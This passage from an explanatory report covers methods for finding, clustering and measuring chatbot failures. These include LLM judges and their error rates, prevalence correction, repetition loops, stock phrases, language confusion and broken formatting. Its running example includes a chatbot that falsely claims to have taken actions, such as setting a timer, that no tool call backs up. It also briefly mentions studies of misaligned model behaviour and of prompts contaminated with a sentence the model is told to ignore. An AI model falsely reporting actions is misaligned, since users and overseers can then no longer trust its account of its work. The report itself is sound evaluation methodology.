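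Five participants both wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to reconsider what the hashtag rule was for after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike".

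Labels from the start of a session may follow a different standard from those at the end, which is a good reason to relabel every trace once the definitions have settled. Some people hide the change in their standard by keeping new grades consistent with earlier ones. One participant twice admitted to marking an output as bad only for this reason.

Strick van Linschoten welcomes drift as a sign that readers understand their data better. That is plausible for the hashtags. The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. A team can reduce this risk by writing down why it loosened a definition and checking that the reason concerns what users need. The study was small, and its task had fairly clear answers. Drift may well be stronger for conversation, where people disagree more about what is good, but Shankar and colleagues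 did not test that.

### Letting software do the grouping

Software can group far more notes than a person can. For *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from a given text, a language model wrote over 30,000 descriptions of errors. *GRACE* then used embeddings to sort them into 138 clusters, but 14% of the descriptions did not fit any cluster. Some clusters were specific, such as one for overlooking data that the text stated plainly, but another contained every kind of faulty inference and needed a second round of clustering. Because 138 clusters were too many to use directly, another step assigned them to a shorter list of types.

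*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups prompts instead of errors. A language model describes the ability that each prompt tests. Software computes embeddings of the descriptions and repeatedly divides the prompts into smaller clusters, forming a tree with single prompts at the tips. The language model then names each branch. A statistical test finds branches where the model being tested scores well below a chosen threshold, and the search moves down the tree until the weakness is specific. On a mathematics benchmark, for instance, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

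EvalTree tests many branches without correcting for the number of tests, so some will look weak by chance. A branch can also look weak because the grading is bad. When Zeng and colleagues applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one branch. Many prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer answers that complied over refusals.

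*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses branches by results as well as by meaning. A language model proposes several ways to divide a set of questions, and the software favours the one that best separates questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Splitting them into two groups of 50 with 35 correct answers each doesn't help locate a weakness, but splitting them into groups with 95% and 45% correct does. The software compares splits using variance, which for right-or-wrong answers is the share right multiplied by the share wrong. Variance is 0.21 for the whole set and averages about 0.15 across the groups with 95% and 45% correct. The software looks for the split that reduces variance most. If it has results from several models, it also favours splits that show differences between them.

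Chen and colleagues built trees from half the questions in each benchmark and checked whether the weak branches stayed weak on the other half. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the correlation between the two rankings of weak branches was 0.80 to 0.94 for *TIDE*, depending on the model. For EvalTree it was 0.10 to 0.80, so a team using EvalTree should retest any weakness on new prompts before acting on it. Stable rankings don't guarantee that a tree has found large weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues picked splits at random from the language model's proposals, the rankings were almost as stable, but the weak branches averaged only 1.5 points below the evaluated model's overall score, compared with 13.6 for *TIDE*. They have not tested *TIDE* on multi-turn conversations.

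EvalTree's tree of prompts shows which requests go badly, but two bad answers to the same request can fail in different ways. Gupta and colleagues therefore cluster the criteria that graders apply to each answer, such as whether it cites the relevant law, so one answer can pass on some branches and fail on others. To compare the two methods, they trained small models on examples aimed at the weaknesses each method had found. The models trained using their method scored 1.0 to 6.5 points higher in seven of eight comparisons on financial and legal tests.

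### Grouping by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) starts from the idea that two tasks may require the same ability if the same models fail both, however different the tasks look. Saban collected results from 18 models on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. Saban then represented each question by its 18 results and, with much less weight, an embedding of its text. Clustering produced 25 groups, about 87% of which mixed questions from different benchmarks.

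To test whether the groups help with a new model, Saban left out each model in turn, rebuilt the groups from the other 17 and used a small number of questions to estimate which groups the missing model was weakest on. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the estimated and actual rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is none. The figure was 0.64 for 50 questions spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 for 50 random questions. With 100 questions, spreading them across the benchmarks did slightly better than using the groups. The comparison also favours Saban's method because the rankings are of the groups themselves.

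Saban then tried the method on five models, using 363 test conversations that ranged from a single turn to long exchanges and tested skills such as recovering from errors and keeping to a format. The largest of the six resulting groups contained 162 conversations that all five models failed, most of them at the greatest length. This suggests that long conversations are hard for every model but doesn't show what goes wrong in them. Saban used only pass and fail results, so failures caused by a forgotten instruction and by an ambiguous question had identical records. The groups that distinguish between models are small. In one group of ten conversations, only DeepSeek's model did well, and Saban treats this pattern as a hypothesis.

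This method needs results from other models, which a company with one live chatbot doesn't have. The company could instead run users' prompts through earlier versions of its chatbot, which might separate long-standing weaknesses from recent regressions.

### What people still do by hand

Husain and Shankar want a person to read the first 30 traces without an agent's help because its early guesses can bias their judgment. The agent may lack information about the product's purpose, and a reader who sees its suggestions first may overlook failures that depend on that purpose. The person also accepts or rejects each of the agent's later suggestions.

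Someone also has to check that the failures are real. Saban's figures imply that every leading model used to select the questions failed 356 of the 500 from MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. GPT-5.4 was one of those models, but Chen and colleagues measured its MMLU score at about 89%. Saban's scoring most likely marked many correct answers as wrong, in which case some of the 25 groups reflect faults in the test. Saban suspects a similar problem in a group of 21 conversations that only GPT-5.4 failed.

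The groups' names also need checking. When Saban had a second model label an earlier set of groups, its labels differed from the first model's mainly over whether a group showed faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. Both labels are guesses about a cause, and a person who reads the failing model's answers can replace these labels with a description of what it did.

People must also decide which types matter most. In the cooking example, repeated recipes could easily outnumber recipes that ignore an allergy, but the team should fix the allergy problem first.

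## Measuring how often each failure occurs

If the 100 traces are a random sample, finding seven ignored requirements means the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. To see whether a rate changes between releases, a team needs labels on thousands of conversations. That is more than people can read, so software does most of the labelling, and its mistakes affect the measured rate.

### Choosing what to count

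A prevalence figure depends on what the team divides by. Suppose the cooking chatbot ignores an allergy in 20 of 10,000 conversations, a prevalence of 0.2%. If users mentioned an allergy in only 200 of the 10,000, the chatbot failed in 10% of the conversations where it could have. The 0.2% figure measures how common the failure is across the product, while the 10% figure measures how well the model handles allergies and won't fall just because more people without allergies start using the chatbot.

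### Rules and LLM judges

Husain and Shankar recommend a code-based check when an objective rule can identify the failure. For false claims of action, a program could search for replies such as "Your timer is set" and check whether each one has a matching tool call. This takes little enough compute to run on all traffic, and it always gives the same result for the same trace. But a program that searches only for set phrases would miss a differently worded claim such as "I've started the countdown".

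An LLM judge can recognize the paraphrase, but its scoring may change without warning. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to check its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vendor's upgrade to the model behind one of these judges cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate. A team should record which version of a judge produced each figure, and run the new version on old conversations before comparing results.

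Judges tend to do better with a narrow question. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned 21 judges that each look for one failure mode, and after tuning, half of them flagged 0.04% or less of a set of invented test cases. Five judges that looked for violations of a wide range of instructions still flagged 2% to 21%. MagicSchool did not deploy the new versions of those five and now favours a separate judge for each important instruction.

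The judge also needs scoring categories that fit the failures it finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's chatbot for ordering food and drink. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality check failed none of those conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where users confirm an order. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice problems. These scores didn't affect the quality check, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

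### Testing a judge against people

To test a judge, people label a set of conversations without seeing its verdicts, and the team compares their labels with the verdicts. Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable responses it passes.

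Overall accuracy can hide a large difference between the two. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |

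Judge B is more accurate than Judge A, but a judge that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 92%. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it has the higher Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When a judge compares two models, the difference it measures in their violation rates is the true difference multiplied by *J*. If the true rates differ by 10 points, Judge A (*J* = 0.61) will measure a difference of about 6 points, and Judge B (*J* = 0.49) about 5.

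Judge A's extra false alarms also add random variation, which *J* doesn't measure. With these figures, the two judges would need about the same number of responses to detect a small difference between models. If only 1% of responses broke the rule, Judge B would need about a tenth fewer than Judge A. *J* is a better guide than accuracy, but specificity should get extra weight when failures are rare.

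Many teams report Cohen's kappa instead, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each flag 10 of 100 traces and five of those are the same, they agree on 90 traces. Two people who each flagged 10 traces at random would agree on 82 on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa this low may mean that the definition is unclear.

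Kappa is less suitable for comparing judges across data sets because it depends on how common the failure is. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a kappa of 0.85 if half the conversations contain the failure, but only 0.25 if 1% do.

### When models agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to use labels on which several models agree instead. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, using 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons between school pupils and tutors. The failures were the pupils' own mistakes, such as using the wrong operation or making an arithmetic slip. Two researchers labelled the excerpts separately, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

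Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed closely with one another (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) but less closely with the researchers' final labels (0.52 to 0.60). The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.57 with those labels, no better than the best single model.

The models all reported too often that a pupil had misunderstood the mathematics, even when there was too little evidence to tell. In one excerpt, the transcript became unclear before the pupil reached an answer. The researchers declined to give a diagnosis, but all three models reported a conceptual gap.

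The human labels were uncertain too. The researchers' initial agreement with each other was a kappa of 0.59, about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels, and the sample deliberately included many hard-to-classify excerpts. But random human error would not explain why all the models tended towards the same diagnosis. Inferring what a pupil misunderstood is harder than checking whether a chatbot set a timer, so the gap between model and human labels may be smaller for failures that are visible in the trace.

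*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single LLM judge outperformed the full panel, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes and the weaker ones diluted the best one's vote. A panel can reduce random variation, but detecting a bias its judges share requires independent labels.

### Correcting the count

Once a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true prevalence from the share of conversations the judge flags. Let *p* be the true prevalence and *q* the share flagged. The flags include real failures that the judge caught and acceptable conversations that it flagged by mistake:

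*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of conversations. The true failure rate is then about (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%. In 1,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 32 of the 35 real failures and 48 of the 965 acceptable conversations, so most of its 80 flags would be wrong.

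The corrected figure also needs an interval that reflects both the number of conversations judged and the number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, base theirs on this variance:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *s* is the judge's sensitivity and *c* is its specificity. The judge labels *n* conversations, and people label *m*₀ acceptable conversations and *m*₁ failures to test the judge. Judging more conversations shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, the second term is usually the largest, so most of the uncertainty comes from testing the judge on too few acceptable conversations.

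If the judge in the example labelled 10,000 conversations, and people had tested it on 100 failures and 100 acceptable conversations, Lee and colleagues' full method would give a 95% interval of 0% to 7.6% for the failure rate. Increasing the acceptable conversations in the test to 1,000 would narrow the interval to 1.8% to 5.2%. Husain and Shankar's 100 to 200 labels may be enough to develop a judge, but they are too few to measure a failure this uncommon.

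The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the new data as in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then stays valid even if failures are more common in one dataset than the other. But a judge may make mistakes more often on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this mistaken gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

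The judge's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any error. Calculating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap.

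Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models. A team that has just retrained its chatbot would therefore need to label some responses from both the new version and the old one.

### Why most alarms for rare failures are false

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is a true case, and a detector catches 95% of true cases but also flags 1% of other messages by mistake. In a million messages, it would flag 95 of the 100 true cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.9%, would be correct.

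The correction formula helps little here. If the detector's real false-positive rate were 1.1% and the team assumed 1%, the estimated prevalence would be more than ten times too high. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest similarly warn that if 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the detections wrong.

A detector's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it finds. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested how well models detect fabricated citations, if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

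At MagicSchool, the original judges raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 invented test cases, and only 24 of those flags were correct. Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote many of the instructions so that the judges flagged only clear failures, chose a suitable model for each judge, and ran most judges several times on the same response. A response reached the main review queue only if every run failed it. That left 88 flags, of which 43 were correct.

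To check that the judges weren't now too lenient, Rohlfs and colleagues also ran them on 570 invented severe failures, and the judges caught all of them. Those cases were deliberately unambiguous, so the result provides little evidence about milder failures. The researchers had also used the 2,482 cases to choose the settings, so the judges may do worse on new cases. A judge this strict about what counts as a failure suits a team that wants a short list of serious problems to investigate, but it would underestimate how common failures are if it missed many borderline cases.

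To estimate how often a rare failure occurs, a team can oversample conversations likely to contain it and then reweight them, as with stratified sampling. At Pinterest, a post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from another model. Each selected post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If a chatbot team made some conversations 20 times as likely to enter the sample, each would count one-twentieth as much. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

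### When a sample contains no failures

When a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, a team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures in the sample, to 5% and solving for *p*. With no failures in 300 conversations, the upper limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

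OpenAI used an LLM judge to look for 19 kinds of bad behaviour in responses to about 100,000 public conversations. In a sample of that size, a behaviour had to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

The rule assumes that whoever checks the sample recognizes every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The ordering chatbot's quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, which would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, but reviewers had confirmed 23 defects in them. The correction formula can't correct this result, because the count would be zero whether there were no failures or the check missed them all.

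### Trying each prompt more than once

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a prompt fails 10% of the time, testing it once will miss the problem 90% of the time, and testing it four times will still miss it about 66% of the time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much failure can be missed by trying each prompt only once. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One prompt, for example, asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on each of four tries.

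The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers in a group had to be right, they averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that was right 97% of the time, with each answer independent, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries and half from prompts it failed only sometimes. These figures don't show how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail, and more than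 half included an image.

A team with a fixed budget can usually estimate prevalence better by trying many prompts once each than by trying a few repeatedly. Repeated tries are more useful for understanding a known failure, because they show whether a prompt fails every time or only sometimes. An engineer can easily reproduce a consistent failure, but an intermittent one may seem to have gone away when it hasn't.

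### Deciding what to fix first

To set priorities, a team has to weigh how common each failure is, how severe it is, and how much work it would take to fix. MagicSchool groups its judges by the severity of the failures they check for. The top group covers student safety, bias and false facts, and the lowest covers incomplete or malformed responses. The judges in the top group had to catch every severe test case before the company would use them.

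The cooking team could give each failure mode a severity score, multiply it by the number of failures, and divide by the days of work that a fix would take. This example assumes that each fix works completely:

| Failure mode | Failures per 10,000 conversations | Severity | Total harm | Days to fix | Harm removed per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the recipe | 500 | 1 | 500 | 10 | 50 |
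| Claims an action it didn't take | 300 | 2 | 600 | 4 | 150 |
| Ignores an allergy | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 8 | 250 |

The team would start with ignored allergies, the rarest of the three failures. False claims would come second, partly because they are quick to fix, and the most common failure would come last.

The order depends on the severity scores, which are judgments. If the team scored an ignored allergy at 50 instead of 100, false claims would move into first place. Many teams would reasonably fix anything that could put a user in hospital before ranking the other failures.

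The order also depends on how well the team has measured each rate. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about one ignored allergy, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1%. The team would learn more from 200 conversations in which users mention an allergy. If the chatbot ignored the allergy in 20 of them, the failure rate in such conversations would probably be between 6% and 15%.

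## Failures of fluency, language and format

Some failures are much easier to count than a chatbot ignoring a user's allergy, because a program can find them without understanding the conversation. These include repeating text endlessly, overusing a stock phrase, answering in the wrong language and producing text that displays badly. Meta's team worked on all of these problems, and Nie and colleagues report how much most of them decreased.

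### Endless repetition

A loop is a response that repeats the same material until it reaches a length limit. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms in Google's Gemma 4 models. In a tight loop, the model writes the same phrase over and over. In a soft loop, it keeps numbering a list but gives the same answer each time. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times.

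Meta looked for loops by counting tokens. This works well for a social chatbot whose replies average 50 to 65 tokens, because a reply of several thousand is very likely a loop. It works poorly for a reasoning model, which may need thousands of tokens to solve a hard problem.

A more direct method is to search for repeated text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appears at least 20 times. That rule would miss the constellations, because the number changes on every line. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore remove the numbers and look for four identical lines in a row, and for exact repeats at the end of a response. When people checked 81 outputs blind, they found that the detector had caught 82% of the loops and that 88% of its flags were correct. It could still mistake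 a song with a repeated line for a loop.

The detector in *EMO* (2026) can catch loops that don't repeat exactly. Once a response passes 4,000 tokens, it measures the share of the latest tokens that are new. It stops the response if that share stays below a tenth of its earlier level for three stretches of 200 tokens. It caught 97% of the looping responses in the set used to calibrate it, with no false alarms.

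Matching text also tends to catch loops late. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that reasoning models return to the same idea in different words before they start repeating sentences. They wrote 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. A small DeepSeek model looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 5%. The DeepSeek model looped on only 6.7% of problems from a mathematics competition, so a loop rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

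Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to imperfect learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers to competition problems when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Suppose that at some point in a proof the larger model takes the next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, it splits the 70% evenly among them, 14% each. Restating the fact is now the most likely choice, so the small model restates it whenever it returns to that point.

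Raising the temperature, a setting that gives less likely tokens a better chance of being chosen, reduces looping. But the small model's answers were still much longer than the large model's, which suggests that the underlying weakness remained. A repetition penalty, another quick remedy, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, including those the text needs to repeat. Under a strong penalty, one Gemma model changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". In 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, it kept writing until it reached the length limit, and its syntax broke down.

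Meta changed the training instead. The team first used token counts to find prompts that caused loops. Nie and colleagues don't explain what happened to those prompts, but the obvious use is to train the model on them.

The second step concerned the end-of-turn token, a hidden marker that ends the model's reply. Both responses in a preference pair normally contain it, so DPO pushes the model to make the same token more likely in one and less likely in the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives this conflict as a probable reason why some models repeated the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta masked the token, leaving it out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes the same change, made for the same reason.

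Finally, the team penalized long responses during RL. The loop rate in live traffic fell by 57.8%, but Nie and colleagues don't give the starting rate or separate the effects of the three steps. Average response length stayed fairly stable across versions despite the length penalty.

Preference training can also make repetition worse. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) found after deployment that 46% of its model's answers repeated a run of eight tokens, compared with 6% for a commercial model. Repetition increased after DPO with only 218 preference pairs.

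Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes a narrower repair. Software finds the token that begins the first repeat, and training makes up to 20 plausible alternatives more likely at that position while changing little else. In an early version of one of the company's models, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Training for too long often created new loops, so the company stops early and sometimes runs a second round on the remaining loops.

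### Stock phrases

A stock phrase that does little harm in one reply becomes a failure when a model repeats it across many, so someone who reads a single conversation may not notice the problem. Meta's model, for example, used "OMG" in 4.14% of responses, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%.

A program can easily count listed phrases, but the team has to decide which phrases to list. *Antislop* (2025) builds its list by comparing a model's output with human writing and keeping the phrases the model overuses. A phrase must appear in responses to at least three prompts, which stops a character's name in one long story from qualifying. A list built from fiction won't suit business emails.

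Lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) had 18 models carry out 112 writing tasks up to ten times each. "Delve" and "tapestry", once familiar signs of machine writing, were typically no more common than in human texts. But the models averaged 1.5 to 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while none of the four human collections had more than 0.041. Those collections were old emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages, so typing habits may explain part of the gap.

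Repeated openings are easier to miss with a phrase list, because each task may have its own. Roongta and colleagues compared the first five words of a model's ten attempts at the same task. If the most common opening accounts for a share *p* of *N* attempts, the score is:

100 × (*p* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

A model that opens six of ten attempts the same way scores 56, and one that never repeats an opening scores 0. Average scores across all the tasks ranged from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large.

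This measure counts an email greeting as repetition, although every email to Carol should greet her by name. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by 1.2 to 8.7 points but hardly changed the ranking. The measure also treats "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings.

It is less clear whether such scores reflect what annoys readers. The overall ranking combined openings with length, paragraph rhythm and stock phrases. Visitors to a website compared pairs of outputs and picked the worse one, but they cast too few votes to confirm or refute that ranking. People also disagree about what counts as formulaic. In an earlier study that Roongta and colleagues cite, agreement between pairs of labellers (kappa) was between −0.15 and 0.29.

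Meta wrote a linter, a program that finds and corrects problems in text by fixed rules, to remove or reduce the model's stock phrases in the SFT data and the RL prompts. The RL prompts are real conversations cut off just before the reply that the model must write. Models tend to copy the style of earlier turns, as the team had confirmed in an experiment with emoji, so a conversation full of "OMG" encourages the model to write it again.

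Repeated phrases fell by 60% in live traffic. If "OMG" fell by the same proportion, it went from appearing in 4.14% of responses to about 1.7%. Nie and colleagues don't publish the linter's rules or say which of the two datasets mattered more. If they measured the fall with the same list of phrases, they would have missed any phrase the model had newly started repeating.

Making a phrase less frequent is often better than banning it. For Llama 3, Meta balanced the share of training examples that contained "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", since an apology is sometimes the right response. Reviewers for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) likewise judged 94% of the most repeated story openings to be clichés, but the rest were conventions such as "once upon a time". Telling a model to avoid clichés is no substitute for training, and in one test it raised the concentration of repeated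 openings from 32.5% to 53.8%.

### The wrong language

Researchers use the term language confusion when a model replies in a language the user did not ask for, directly or by implication. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) also applies the term to replies that switch language partway through.

The usual detector is a language identifier, a small model that predicts the language of a text. The one used in *CC-Tuning* (2025) recognizes 176 languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) scores models by line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. A simpler program checks which script each character belongs to. It can find Chinese characters in a Hebrew sentence but can't distinguish English from Hindi written in Latin letters. A reply can also be in the right language but the wrong script, so Meta's checks on Llama 3's training data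 required replies to Hindi prompts in Latin letters to use Latin letters too.

Both kinds of detector raise false alarms when a reply mixes languages for good reason. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, give the examples of computer code, names such as "iPhone" and language lessons. They measured true confusion on a translation test, counting responses that contained characters from an unintended script:

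| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

When Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong script, it ranked the wrong token first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among its top three 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict which scripts the next token should use and blocked tokens in other scripts. In another Qwen model, this cut the share of responses with stray Latin text from 4.4% to 0.4%. The method can't stop a model from answering a Spanish speaker in English, because both languages use Latin letters. It would also hide the symptom if stray characters came from a fault in the serving software, as they did at Anthropic.

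A switch of language can also be mistaken for a wrong answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put one irrelevant Hindi sentence, which included an instruction to ignore it, before each of 500 English trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers, while four other small models did so in 1.2% or fewer. Automatic scoring put Llama's rate of wrong answers at 71%, because it rejected correct answers in Hindi script, such as "Colombia". Of the 148 answers that were right without the Hindi sentence and switched script with it, 120 were still right. Counting those as correct lowered the rate to 47%, not far above the 41.6% without the Hindi sentence. A team that relied on the 71% figure might have tried to improve the model's knowledge, although most of the added failures came from its choice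 of script.

Meta's chatbots had the opposite problem. They replied to Hindi speakers in English and sometimes added English translations that nobody had requested. The team built SFT and DPO data from failures in live traffic. Nie and colleagues don't describe the examples, but the SFT responses were presumably in Hindi, and the preference data probably paired a preferred Hindi reply with a rejected English one. SFT alone might not have been enough. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspect that ordinary fine-tuning leaves language confusion in place because it doesn't penalize the wrong language. Adding such a penalty kept their models' language consistent even at high temperatures.

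The team also collected preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English. RL comes after SFT and DPO, so an uncorrected reward model would probably have pushed the chatbot back into English. Nie and colleagues don't explain the bias, but one likely source is the Llama model on which Meta built its reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English, while one built on Qwen favoured Chinese. It suggests that each preference reflects the main language of the base model's pre-training text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found the same bias in LLM judges, some of which almost always prefer an English answer even when the question is in another language. A team should therefore not rely on an LLM judge to choose between a reply in English and one in the user's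 language.

Meta reduced language failures on a hard evaluation set from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. A hard set over-represents the prompts that cause trouble, so Hindi speakers would have experienced lower starting rates than these. If one Hindi prompt in 50 were as hard as those in the set and the others never failed, the rate of language failures in live use would have fallen from 1.5% to 0.03%.

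### Broken formatting and walls of text

Many chatbots format their replies with Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark bold type, headings and lists. If the model puts two asterisks before a bold phrase but omits the two after it, the reader sees asterisks instead of bold type. Nie and colleagues report a figure of 37% for unclosed or broken formatting but don't say what it is a percentage of. The linter that removed stock phrases also made the Markdown consistent, but they report no separate result for that change.

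A format checker can flag any unpaired formatting mark. It may wrongly flag an asterisk used as a multiplication sign, and it will pass a correctly written table even if the app can't display tables. The most reliable test is to run the reply through the software that displays it to users.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a DPO stage for formatting alone. Each pair contained the same reasoning in good and bad formatting, and the Ling team masked everything except the formatting so that training would not discourage the shared reasoning. Meta's reason for masking a token was that both responses shared it. All seven scores in the report's comparison rose, by 0.4 to 6.6 points.

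A wall of text is a long reply without paragraph breaks or other structure, which is especially hard to read on a phone. Meta detected these with a rule that Nie and colleagues don't specify. A team might flag any paragraph of more than 150 words, though that would also flag some good storytelling and miss a reply split into dozens of needless bullet points. Across Meta's 15 versions, walls of text fell from over 10% of responses to under 5%. The share of responses containing lists changed much less, so the model does not seem to have simply replaced walls of text with lists.

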